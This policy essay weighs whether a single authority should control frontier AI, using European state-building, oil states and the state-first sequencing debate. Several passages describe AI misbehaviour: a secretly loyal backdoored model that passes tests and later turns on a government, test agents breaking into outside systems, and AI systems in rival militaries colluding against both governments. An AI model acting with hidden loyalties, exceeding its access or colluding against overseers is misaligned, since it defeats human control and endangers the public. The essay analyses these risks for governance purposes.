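These projections assume that the controls stay in place. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Washington licensed some sales, but *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that no H200s had shipped. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

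Chinese developers can also rent foreign chips through cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless it makes sellers identify their customers. Export controls thus face the same difficulty as controls at home, because chips are easiest to count when many are in one place.

Borders also matter less for AI than they did for armies. A foreign king's cannon entered the kingdom only if his army brought it in, but anyone in Ohio can download a Chinese open-weight model. Some of these models are good enough to replace American products for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. A government that took over every American developer would therefore not have a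 monopoly even in its own territory unless it also stopped people from using foreign models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each new American intervention makes Chinese open models more attractive, because users expect Washington to have less power over those models.

If the United States made its AI developers part of the state, Beijing might do the same. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has little need to seize its developers, since it already steers them through registration rules, state contracts and access to compute, and a takeover could drive away its best engineers. But an American takeover would give Chinese officials more reason to treat American developers as a military threat and bring their own under closer control. Each government would then have disarmed its own companies and would face the other with a stronger arsenal,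 as Tilly's kings did.

### A global monopoly

To control all frontier AI, one authority would have to defeat the other states or persuade them to agree. Sam Altman's "Eliezer plan", in which the leader cuts everyone else off from chips, is closer to conquest than to a king suppressing his dukes. European kings are a poor guide to it, because none of them disarmed all the other kings.

The Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering by agreement, is a better precedent for an AI treaty. However, privateers were losing their military value by then, while AI is gaining it. The declaration let every government keep its navy. A similar treaty on AI might ban certain systems for everyone, or require states to accept inspection, without giving any state a monopoly.

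Some officials and companies are interested in such an arrangement. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international body like the one Altman favours, possibly including China. It also reports that a dialogue on governing frontier models was up for discussion at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

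Inspectors would count chips, visit large data centres and check that nobody exceeded an agreed limit on training. They could do much of this at first, since Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and known details of Huawei's chips. Their task would get harder as training required less compute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI systems that do AI research could make compute requirements fall faster. Advocates of a treaty therefore have good reason to push for inspections soon, while dangerous training still needs buildings that satellites can find. Governments could begin inspections without transferring any data centre to a single owner.

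## Whether the holder of an AI monopoly would still need its population

Another part of Premise 5 is that the conditions that let rights follow disarmament in Europe hold for AI. European rulers mostly conceded rights to people who could withhold taxes, loans or military service. An AI monopoly would lead to rights by the same route only if its holder still depended on other people for things it could not easily take by force. Three works from 2025 give reasons to doubt that this dependence would continue.

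*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep governments and economies fairly close to human interests by voting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work that both depend on. Their influence as workers is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply, that influence would disappear, and votes would probably count for less too. This could happen even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its owner asked. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI with one funded by oil. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a faster route, in which a few people use AI to take over a state.

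### Taxes and credit

American workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. A government that taxes this income gains when people are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. If AI did most of the work, its tax revenue would come from profits from AI instead.

Olson's reasoning about the stationary bandit shows how this could change what a ruler builds. Suppose a self-interested ruler collects 30% of all income, and a school costs 100. While people do the work, the school raises their future earnings by 500. Once AI has taken most of the jobs, the same school raises earnings by only 100. The ruler's extra tax is:

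0.3 × 500 = 150 in the first case, and 0.3 × 100 = 30 in the second.

He builds the school only in the first case. These figures are invented and leave out voters, who may want schools for reasons other than earnings.

A government could tax AI and pay everybody an income. People might then live well, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. The estates of Brandenburg could refuse the elector's tax, but someone who lives on a monthly payment from the state has no tax to refuse, and the state can stop the payment. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax, so its supporters also need to explain why it would last.

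Some people would still have property that the state needed. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, factories and data centres to keep their value, so the owner of a power station could bargain with the state, but a café owner could not. Poland's nobles were in a similar position, and they bargained in their own interest. A state that had taken over its AI developers would not even have to bargain with the developers' shareholders.

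Lenders may keep their leverage longer than workers, because data centres cost a great deal before they earn anything. Anthropic's commitments, for example, far exceed what it raised when it listed its shares. A government building on that scale would have to tax or borrow heavily, and its lenders could demand conditions. They would lose this power once AI revenue covered the cost of expansion, as the Brandenburg estates lost theirs once the elector had his army. Lenders mainly want to be repaid. After 1688 this gave them a reason to support Parliament, but a pension fund lending to an AI monopoly would have no obvious reason to insist on free elections.

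### Soldiers, officials and the threat of leaving

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons human soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the people it recruits from, its own forces might overthrow it, as James II's commanders helped to do in 1688, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. A government with autonomous weapons would face less risk of either. Better surveillance would also help it find protest organisers before a protest began, which would make revolt a much weaker last resort.

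Officials restrained rulers too, often for selfish reasons. French judges owned their offices, and China's emperor could not watch his magistrates closely. AI officials could record every decision and would own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less petty corruption and better public services. But it would also lose clerks who quietly ignore cruel instructions or warn journalists about them. Its decisions might also be too complicated for citizens to review and challenge without help from more AI.

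The threat that subjects would leave restrained the princes in Lane's account, since serfs ran away to towns and merchants moved their money. This threat works only if losing those people would hurt the ruler and someone else will take them in. A government that does not need workers loses little when they emigrate, and a neighbour that doesn't need them either has no economic reason to admit them. Engineers with rare skills could still threaten to leave as long as AI cannot do their jobs. Under a global monopoly, nobody would have another state to go to.

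Competition between states pushes governments to replace human soldiers and administrators with AI, because a country that keeps them may fall behind one that does not. Even a government that values its citizens' influence might therefore give it up. This is an argument for a global AI monopoly, since its holder would not face that pressure. The holder could keep people in important jobs, although it would not need to.

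### Seizing power with fewer helpers

People who attempt a coup usually need many others to help them or at least stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need, even in an established democracy, and describe three ways it might do so.

A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. He would then not need any officer to agree to an illegal order. He might not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in barracks.

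The leaders of an AI developer could instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It might pass every test, be deployed in military robots, and later turn on the government. The badges worn by an English lord's men gave the king's judges initial evidence of whom they served, but a secretly loyal model would look the same as an honest one. If developers use it to help train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

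A few officials could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, while everyone else had weaker models. Cotra has a similar worry about a company with a long lead, but the people responsible could equally be civil servants.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing the best systems among several institutions, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent providers. An AI monopoly by definition rules out having several independent providers, so its advocates would have to find another check.

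A coup using robots would also be harder than it sounds, because robots need fuel, repairs and ammunition, and people will probably supply these for some years. If the technicians walk out, a general's robots may stop working within days. The danger of a coup therefore depends on how much of this supporting work AI has taken over, as well as on how many weapons it controls.

### What oil did to democracy

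Oil-rich states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test of these fears because their governments can fund themselves without taxing people's work. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the concept to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy observed that a government with oil money is independent of its citizens and can more easily buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed an old slogan to sum up the theory as "no representation without taxation".

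Lack of dependence does not settle how a ruler treats people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

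Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every plot and defeat an uprising with drones. They add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them once the fear has passed. Welfare can also come without accountability, as in Oman, where people gained hospitals but not the power to replace their sultan. Premise 3 is about rights, so an AI monopoly that provided generous welfare would not be enough to confirm it.

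Scholars disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticize earlier studies for comparing countries with one another over short periods, because oil producers differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil. They assembled data going back as far as 1800 to follow each country over time, and found no general tendency for resources to sustain dictatorship.

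*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) split Haber and Menaldo's data by date. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. With a threshold of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. This recent change was hard to see in the full data because most of the two centuries they cover came before any country produced oil in important quantities.

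Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo counted 45 of 53 resource-rich states as unharmed largely because most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had moved further towards democracy in the same years, and only a comparison with them can show oil's effect.

Andersen and Ross's explanation is awkward for anyone who wants to nationalise AI. Until about 1970, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and from then on the money went to the state. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a threat to democracy when governments took it over from private firms. But the price of oil also rose sharply in the 1970s, so it is difficult to tell how much of the effect was due to ownership and how much to the amount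 of money.

Smith and Waldner find that oil's harmful effect on democracy is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears when they correct for survivorship bias among the region's small principalities. Elsewhere, oil may even have helped new democracies last. Latin American producers have tended to become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico both gave up long-standing authoritarian governments while producing oil.

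On balance, the evidence suggests that a government that does not need its citizens' taxes can sometimes resist pressure for democracy. This evidence comes mostly from whether dictatorships became democratic, so it is weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. Oil also replaces only taxes. Saudi Arabia still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and its oil will eventually run out or lose its value, which gives it a reason to develop its people's skills. AI could end several kinds of dependence on citizens at once and would keep improving, so a weak effect from oil is not much reassurance about AI.

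### Obedience

Early modern soldiers obeyed their rulers well enough to win battles, but no king could rely on them to carry out every order. Their religion, families, unpaid wages and expectations about who would win limited their obedience, and the king controlled only some of these.

Suppose a ruler needs twenty commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is:

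0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Suppose that copies of one AI model run all twenty units. If the copies respond alike, they all obey or all refuse, and the chance that they all obey is 90%. The example exaggerates the contrast, because human commanders also watch one another, as James II's officers did. Still, part of a human army can refuse, so a ruler has reason to be cautious even when most of his men are loyal. An army run by one model is more likely to obey or refuse as a whole, and which it does depends largely on its training.

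One proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues developed, is to train AI to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this idea extends the law of agency. A human employee must obey the law even when his employer tells him to break it, and the employer should not profit from having someone else do the harm. An AI agent would have the same duty. Cotra's proposal for law-abiding models is similar. Such a model might be more reliable than a soldier, because nobody could frighten it by threatening its family.

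*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. A crime that requires intent is hard to apply to software, and some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when a very large number of fast AI agents do. For instance, a police officer may lawfully watch someone in the street, but software that watches everybody all the time creates a different kind of state. Anthropic made a similar argument when it refused to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

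The proposal also assumes that the person giving the orders does not make the law. That was true of British kings after 1689, but the king of Prussia made the law himself, so a law-abiding army would have done little to restrain him. Whoever controls a model's training can also change what it refuses to do. Training AI to obey the law would restrain the holder of a monopoly only if other people could inspect the training, stop the holder from changing it, and keep control of the law.

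### When AI obeys nobody

So far the argument has assumed that AI obeys somebody. During 2026 several developers found that their agents sometimes did not. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The companies owned the weights and controlled access to the computers the agents ran on, but they had not prevented the break-ins. The incidents are good evidence that possessing an AI system does not yet guarantee control over it. They do not show that AI can escape control for good, because they happened during tests and the companies took steps to contain the agents.

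An unreliable AI army would threaten its owner as well as his subjects. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he cannot easily use people to control it at the same time, and that his coup would therefore make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Cotra argues that if two countries' armed forces both depend on AI and neither military's systems are really under human control, the systems might cooperate against both governments, even if they have different goals.

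A cautious ruler would therefore keep human soldiers and inspectors for some time, which would preserve part of the old restraint. He would also depend on the engineers who could tell whether the AI was obeying him. They might become as indispensable as Wallenstein's colonels were to Emperor Ferdinand. But a few hundred specialists would be more likely to win privileges for themselves than rights for everyone. If they made the AI fully reliable, they would remove the ruler's main reason to be cautious.

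### Elections and wide access to AI

People in a democracy have a claim on the government that does not depend on their work. Pensioners and the unemployed can vote, and parties compete for their support. In a country that already had elections and independent courts, AI could take over the economy without giving politicians an immediate reason to neglect the public.

Norway's experience supports this reply. It was an established democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already highly democratic did not. Drago and Laine think few states could copy Norway, but the United States is at least better placed to do so than Equatorial Guinea was.

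Election results still need people to enforce them. If a defeated president refuses to leave, his opponents rely on officials who will not falsify the count and soldiers who will not defend him. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower failure, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much.

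Wide access to AI might make citizens stronger. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he counts the AI itself as a party. He works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, but he notes that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedoms. He wants developers and governments to make and deploy AI in ways that distribute power. Drago and Laine also favour technology that keeps people economically useful and puts AI in their hands.

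A tenant could use capable AI to contest an eviction, and a local newspaper could use it to audit a ministry's accounts. But if citizens rent their AI from the monopoly's data centres, the holder can cut off anyone who uses it to oppose him. Open-weight models on people's own machines would be harder to withdraw, though they would usually be weaker and more open to misuse. In either case, better arguments help only where a court, a voter or an official can act on them. Wide access to AI is therefore more likely to strengthen existing institutions than to replace the bargaining power people get from being able to stop work.

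### How long people will remain necessary

These fears all concern AI that can do nearly everything people do, which does not exist yet. By late 2026, AI had displaced only a limited number of workers. Governments still relied largely on taxes that people paid, and their soldiers and officials were still human. Even a government with excellent AI would need people to build power stations, repair machines and run the factories that make chips.

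*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a related assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI keeps advancing while people lose their influence. If AI did as much damage to economies and governments as some of these accounts predict, it might also interrupt the supply of the chips and electricity it needs. Workers in a few critical industries could have considerable leverage for years. But some of the most important work happens in Taiwan and the Netherlands, and depending on foreign engineers gives an American government no reason to grant rights to teachers in Ohio.

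Limited displacement so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. High employment today is equally consistent with this forecast and with the view that people will always find new work. To tell the two apart, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of important business decisions that AI makes. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached the Saudi figure, the government would have much less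 financial reason to listen to everyone else.

The second half of premise 5 is therefore plausible only if the holder of an AI monopoly still relies on human work, or if the monopoly begins under institutions strong enough to survive when that reliance ends. Early modern kings always needed taxpayers and soldiers, however powerful they became, but the holder of an AI monopoly might stop needing people. People would then have to rely on powers they had secured while the holder still needed their cooperation.

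## Concentrating power first and constraining it later

The argument from precedent concludes that one authority should take control of frontier AI now, and that others should make it answerable later. Political scientists have long argued about the same order for countries, in what is called the "sequencing" debate. One side wants a country to build a capable state before it holds free elections. The other side thinks a ruler who has built such a state will rarely let anyone else control it.

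### The case for building the state first

Samuel Huntington wrote in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that "authority has to exist before it can be limited". He was thinking of the coups and riots in Asia, Africa and Latin America after 1945, which he blamed on people entering politics faster than parties and ministries could absorb them. PRIO's *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* credits Francis Fukuyama with a later version of this view, in which a country that hopes to become like "Denmark", his shorthand for a rich and stable democracy, has to build its state before it democratises.

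Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder (2007), in *The Sequencing “Fallacy”*, argue that countries taking their first steps from dictatorship towards elections are especially likely to fight civil and foreign wars. They support this with statistics on past wars and with cases. In The National Interest's *Prone to Violence*, they cite the nationalism that took hold in much of the former Yugoslavia, and Pakistan's alternation between military rule and illiberal democracy. They advise building a working bureaucracy and a sound legal system before holding mass elections. But a court that can overrule officials is a check on power, so even this sequence introduces one check early.

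Fukuyama is less sure of this sequence than his reputation suggests. In *Building Democracy After Conflict*, Fukuyama (2005) observes that state-building tries to create power while democracy promotion tries to limit it, and he sees no ideal way to reconcile them. In a passage quoted in a review on Oxfam's blog, he writes that "no country can realistically try to imitate Prussia", which built its state through a century and a half of military struggle.

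### Kings who could compel their nobles

The best historical support for concentrating power first comes from Deborah Boucoyannis. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), she argues that representation began as a legal duty, which only a strong king could impose on powerful people. Tilly and many others, by contrast, held that rulers granted rights because they were weak and needed money.

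Her book *Kings as Judges* (2021) explains how this duty turned into a limit on the king. English kings asked for taxes too irregularly to keep an assembly going, but their subjects always had lawsuits and petitions, and Parliament was the main place to bring them. Nobles had to attend for this business, and once they were meeting regularly they could organise against the king. As evidence that the English crown was stronger than the French, Boucoyannis compares how heavily each taxed its nobles and how much unpaid judicial work each got from its subjects. In France, paid officials did much of the work that English kings made their subjects do for nothing.

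If she is right, premise 3 is somewhat more plausible, because power did come before constraint in the country with the most successful parliament. But the kings in her account had not disarmed anyone. In 1258 armed barons forced Henry III to accept a council and regular parliaments, and in 1264 they captured him in battle. The Tudors began breaking up noble retinues more than two centuries later. Medieval kings were strong in the sense that they could make a great lord appear in court and accept a judgment. The equivalent today would be a government that can make an AI developer open its records and appear in court, which it can do without taking the developer's model weights.

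### Whether strong rulers keep the promise

Thomas Carothers, who studies efforts to promote democracy, gave the debate its name. Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, argues that the sequence depends on autocrats acting against their own interests, because impartial judges, equality before the law and a civil service with its own authority all directly threaten a dictator. He recommends gradualism, in which a country introduces elements of political competition early, such as local elections and independent newspapers, even if full democracy is some way off.

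Carothers concedes that democratisation needs a state with a monopoly on force and a minimum of competence. This concession gives little support to advocates of an AI monopoly, because the American government already meets that standard. His argument is mainly about incentives, and he offers no statistical test.

Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First*, used data from 1789 to 2015 to ask which features of a state help a new democracy last. They separated control over territory, which is close to Weber's monopoly, from the impartiality of officials. In their fullest comparison, covering 104 countries, the best impartiality score at the first transition to democracy was associated with a yearly risk of breakdown 5.9 percentage points lower than the worst score. The difference for territorial control was 2.9 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Perhaps most states that held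 elections already controlled nearly all their territory, which would make any effect hard to detect. Still, the result is better evidence for having impartial officials in place early than for having complete control.

Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues, in *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, compared the histories of more than 180 countries and found that those which built the state before democratising did not grow faster. They add that the few autocrats who do build working states, as in China, are very reluctant to give up power. Capable authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan did give way to democracy from the late 1980s, but both relied on American protection and on educated workers who could protest and strike. A ruler who needed neither would have been under less pressure to give way.

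Germany shows how long it can take to constrain power after concentrating it. The elector of Brandenburg stopped asking his estates for consent in the 1650s, and his successors acquired one of Europe's best civil services. *How Democracy Was Born* (Berman, 2007) describes how Germany, after unification in 1871, had the rule of law and an elected parliament, but the chancellor did not need parliament's support to stay in office and the kaiser alone controlled foreign policy. By 1914 most voters backed parties that wanted a freer system, and some conservatives were willing to risk war to prevent one. Full parliamentary government came only with defeat in 1918. Berman thinks very few of today's established democracies followed the orderly path that people attribute to England, which is evidence against any fixed sequence, including one that puts democracy first.

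In *Democracy First or State First*, Jørgen Møller doubts that Europe ever built strong states first and constrained them later. He points out that assemblies already restrained rulers when large-scale state-building began in the sixteenth century. Even where kings later suppressed the assemblies, some legal limits and lesser bodies survived, and nineteenth-century democrats built on them. He contrasts these countries with Russia, which he says never had representative institutions. This comparison is weak because it rests on one country, which differed from western Europe in many other ways. But his point about timing fits England and Brandenburg, where assemblies existed before standing armies.

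### State and society growing together

A third view is that neither side should come first. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic, and Inclusive States*, model a contest in which rulers and ordinary citizens can each invest in becoming more powerful. When they are closely matched, each has to keep investing to avoid falling behind, and both become more capable. If one side starts far ahead, the other gives up, and the country ends up with a despotic state or a weak one. In a later book, according to MIT News, they call this race the "Red Queen effect", after Lewis Carroll, and the range of conditions in which it can continue the "narrow corridor".

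*Weak, Despotic or Inclusive* (2023) illustrates its model with Prussia as the despotic outcome, Montenegro as the weak one and Switzerland as the balanced one. These three cases cannot test the model. Prussia also fits poorly with the model's claim that balanced states become the most capable, because Prussian revenue relative to wages was close to Britain's.

In 2014, Sebastián Mazzuca and Gerardo Munck argued for a more cautious version of the same view, mostly on conceptual grounds. They held that elected governments can repair some weaknesses of the state while they govern, so a country need not finish building its state before it democratizes. According to Andersen and Doucette, Mazzuca and Munck also judged the few systematic tests up to then inconclusive.

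The corridor model suggests that an AI monopoly would be hard to constrain later. In the model, a public that has become much weaker than the state stops trying to catch up, so it remains behind after the emergency ends.

### The same argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the United States to start something like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies. He assumed that the constitutional checks on the government would also apply to the project, and did not propose leaving accountability until later.

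Proposals since then have been more conditional. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test advanced models at the Department of Energy. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the programme would also recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Any takeover would therefore come after testing. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail financially and then turn them into national laboratories under Congress. Spencer Ackerman demands confiscation now, and Noah Smith tells developers to submit. Both come closer to the conclusion's order of power first and constraints later, though neither argues that the constraints should wait.

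The argument for making them wait therefore has to be put together from its parts. It needs four claims:

- The danger from frontier AI is urgent.
- Separate developers cannot contain it.
- Setting up checks first would delay consolidation.
- Others can add the checks once the danger has passed.

The first claim has become easier to defend. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But progress that fast would leave just as little time to constrain whoever holds the monopoly. An advocate can answer that a catastrophe may be permanent, whereas bad governments eventually fall, although a government that no longer needs its people may not.

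On the second claim, competition does push developers to hurry, and each can say that slowing down alone would achieve little. Yet governments can stop a developer without owning it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that it restored access on 1 July. This shows only that Washington can stop one domestic company for a few weeks. Stopping all American developers would be much harder, and foreign developers would be out of reach with or without nationalisation.

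The third claim is probably true, since Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by October. How much the delay matters depends on the risks on each side. Suppose that putting checks first takes three extra months, and that each month of divided control carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that consolidation would prevent. Waiting then adds a risk of:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Suppose that waiting also reduces the chance of a permanently unaccountable authority from 40% to 10%. Waiting is then better unless the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as that authority (30 ÷ 3 = 10). If the monthly danger is 10%, waiting adds 27 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and going ahead at once is justified if the catastrophe would be more than about 1.1 times as bad (30 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.1). These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about the order of steps may be disagreeing about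 numbers like these.

Checks on a central power can also help it build capacity faster. England's revenue grew fastest after Parliament had limited the king's power, and AI researchers might work more willingly for a public body they trusted not to misuse their work. The benefit took several years to appear in England, though, which is longer than some forecasts of AI progress allow.

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence for the fourth claim, because it shows a democracy concentrating control of a decisive weapon first and supervising it later. The US Army built the atomic bomb in secret, with most of Congress unaware of it. In 1946, a year after the war ended, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the programme to a civilian commission overseen by a joint committee of both houses. This was possible because the army still depended on Congress for funding and the president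 still faced elections. Both checks existed before the bomb and remained in force throughout the project. The fourth claim is plausible for an AI monopoly under the same checks, but much less plausible for one that can fund and defend itself.

### Before, at or after the transfer

Some checks are of little use unless they start before the transfer of control. Outside evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems and how they normally behave. If they arrive after consolidation, whoever holds control decides what they see. Britain's evaluators already have this problem. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain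 access to models as one of ten gaps.

People handing over control can also build checks into the transfer while they can still refuse it. In February 1689 the English assembly had its Declaration of Rights read aloud to William and Mary before offering them the crown. William's need for taxes bound him, since the reading alone could not bind a man whose army was already in London.

Split custody would belong in such a bargain. One body would hold the weights and another would run the computers, so neither could use the best models alone. Schneier and Sanders propose a similar division for economic reasons, with a national laboratory developing the models and local or regional utilities running the data centres. If each body had a 20% chance of falling under the control of someone who wanted to abuse it, and these chances were independent, the risk that both would fall is:

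0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If one president appoints the heads of both, the risk could be close to 20% again. The regional utilities would therefore do more good if they answered to state governments.

A time-limited mandate would give the authority control for, say, two years. Rome appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they stepped down. In 82 BC Sulla, whose soldiers were loyal to him personally, became dictator with no time limit. An expiry date works only if others stop cooperating once it passes, as English merchants could when a tax expired. The expiry of an AI mandate would therefore need to cut off something that outsiders supply, such as electricity, chips or money.

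If the legislature has to renew the mandate, the wording of the law greatly affects how easily legislators can end it. If the mandate lapses unless Congress votes to extend it, 218 members of the House could end it by voting no, with everyone present. If it continues until Congress passes a law to stop it, the president can veto that law, and his opponents then need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him. In 2019, both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him.

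Checks introduced after power is transferred depend on the holder's agreement or on someone the holder still needs. The table lists the latest sensible time to start each design and who could still enforce it.

| Design | Start no later than | Who could enforce it after consolidation | How the holder could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Before the transfer | A court or legislature that acts on their reports | Deny them access |
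| Split custody | At the transfer | Data-centre operators who answer to somebody else | Appoint both custodians or build its own data centres |
| Time-limited mandate | At the transfer | Suppliers and officials who stop cooperating at the end | Stockpile chips or declare an emergency |
| Legislative renewal | At the transfer | Either house, while it controls money the holder needs | Live on its own revenue |
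| Courts | Before the transfer | Judges, and the officials who carry out their orders | Ignore the orders, or leave nobody able to sue |

Nobody in the third column commands an AI of their own, so all they can do is refuse to cooperate.

### A standards authority run by developers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would begin with checks and gain stronger powers later. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that developers would at first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis said the body "could be ratcheted up", even to coordinate a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal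 power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are preparing is weaker than either. OpenAI said on 15 September that the three companies were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have no government oversight, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

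The AI authority would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. No equivalent body would oversee the AI authority. The authority's founders had also not settled whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others, according to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*.

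Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose the authority because they think it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Both have commercial reasons to object, since Meta is trying to catch up and Nvidia sells chips to newcomers. But their objection has merit, because the founders would help write the tests that later rivals have to pass, and testing would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compliance cost of 50 million dollars a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns 50 billion and 10% for one that earns 500 million. Hassabis's plan exempted start-ups and universities whose models were below the frontier, but a start-up would lose that protection once its models were good enough to threaten the large companies.

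If the tests did drive out newcomers, a body meant to restrain developers would leave fewer of them and bring an AI monopoly closer. It would also be unable to restrain the resulting monopoly. A self-regulator can discipline a member because the other members want the rules to apply to their competitor. If the founders merged, as in Altman's "Demis plan", the authority would have only one member, which would provide all its funding and could leave.

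### Powers to halt a model

A legal power to halt a model does not depend on the developers' goodwill. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill to create such a power. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

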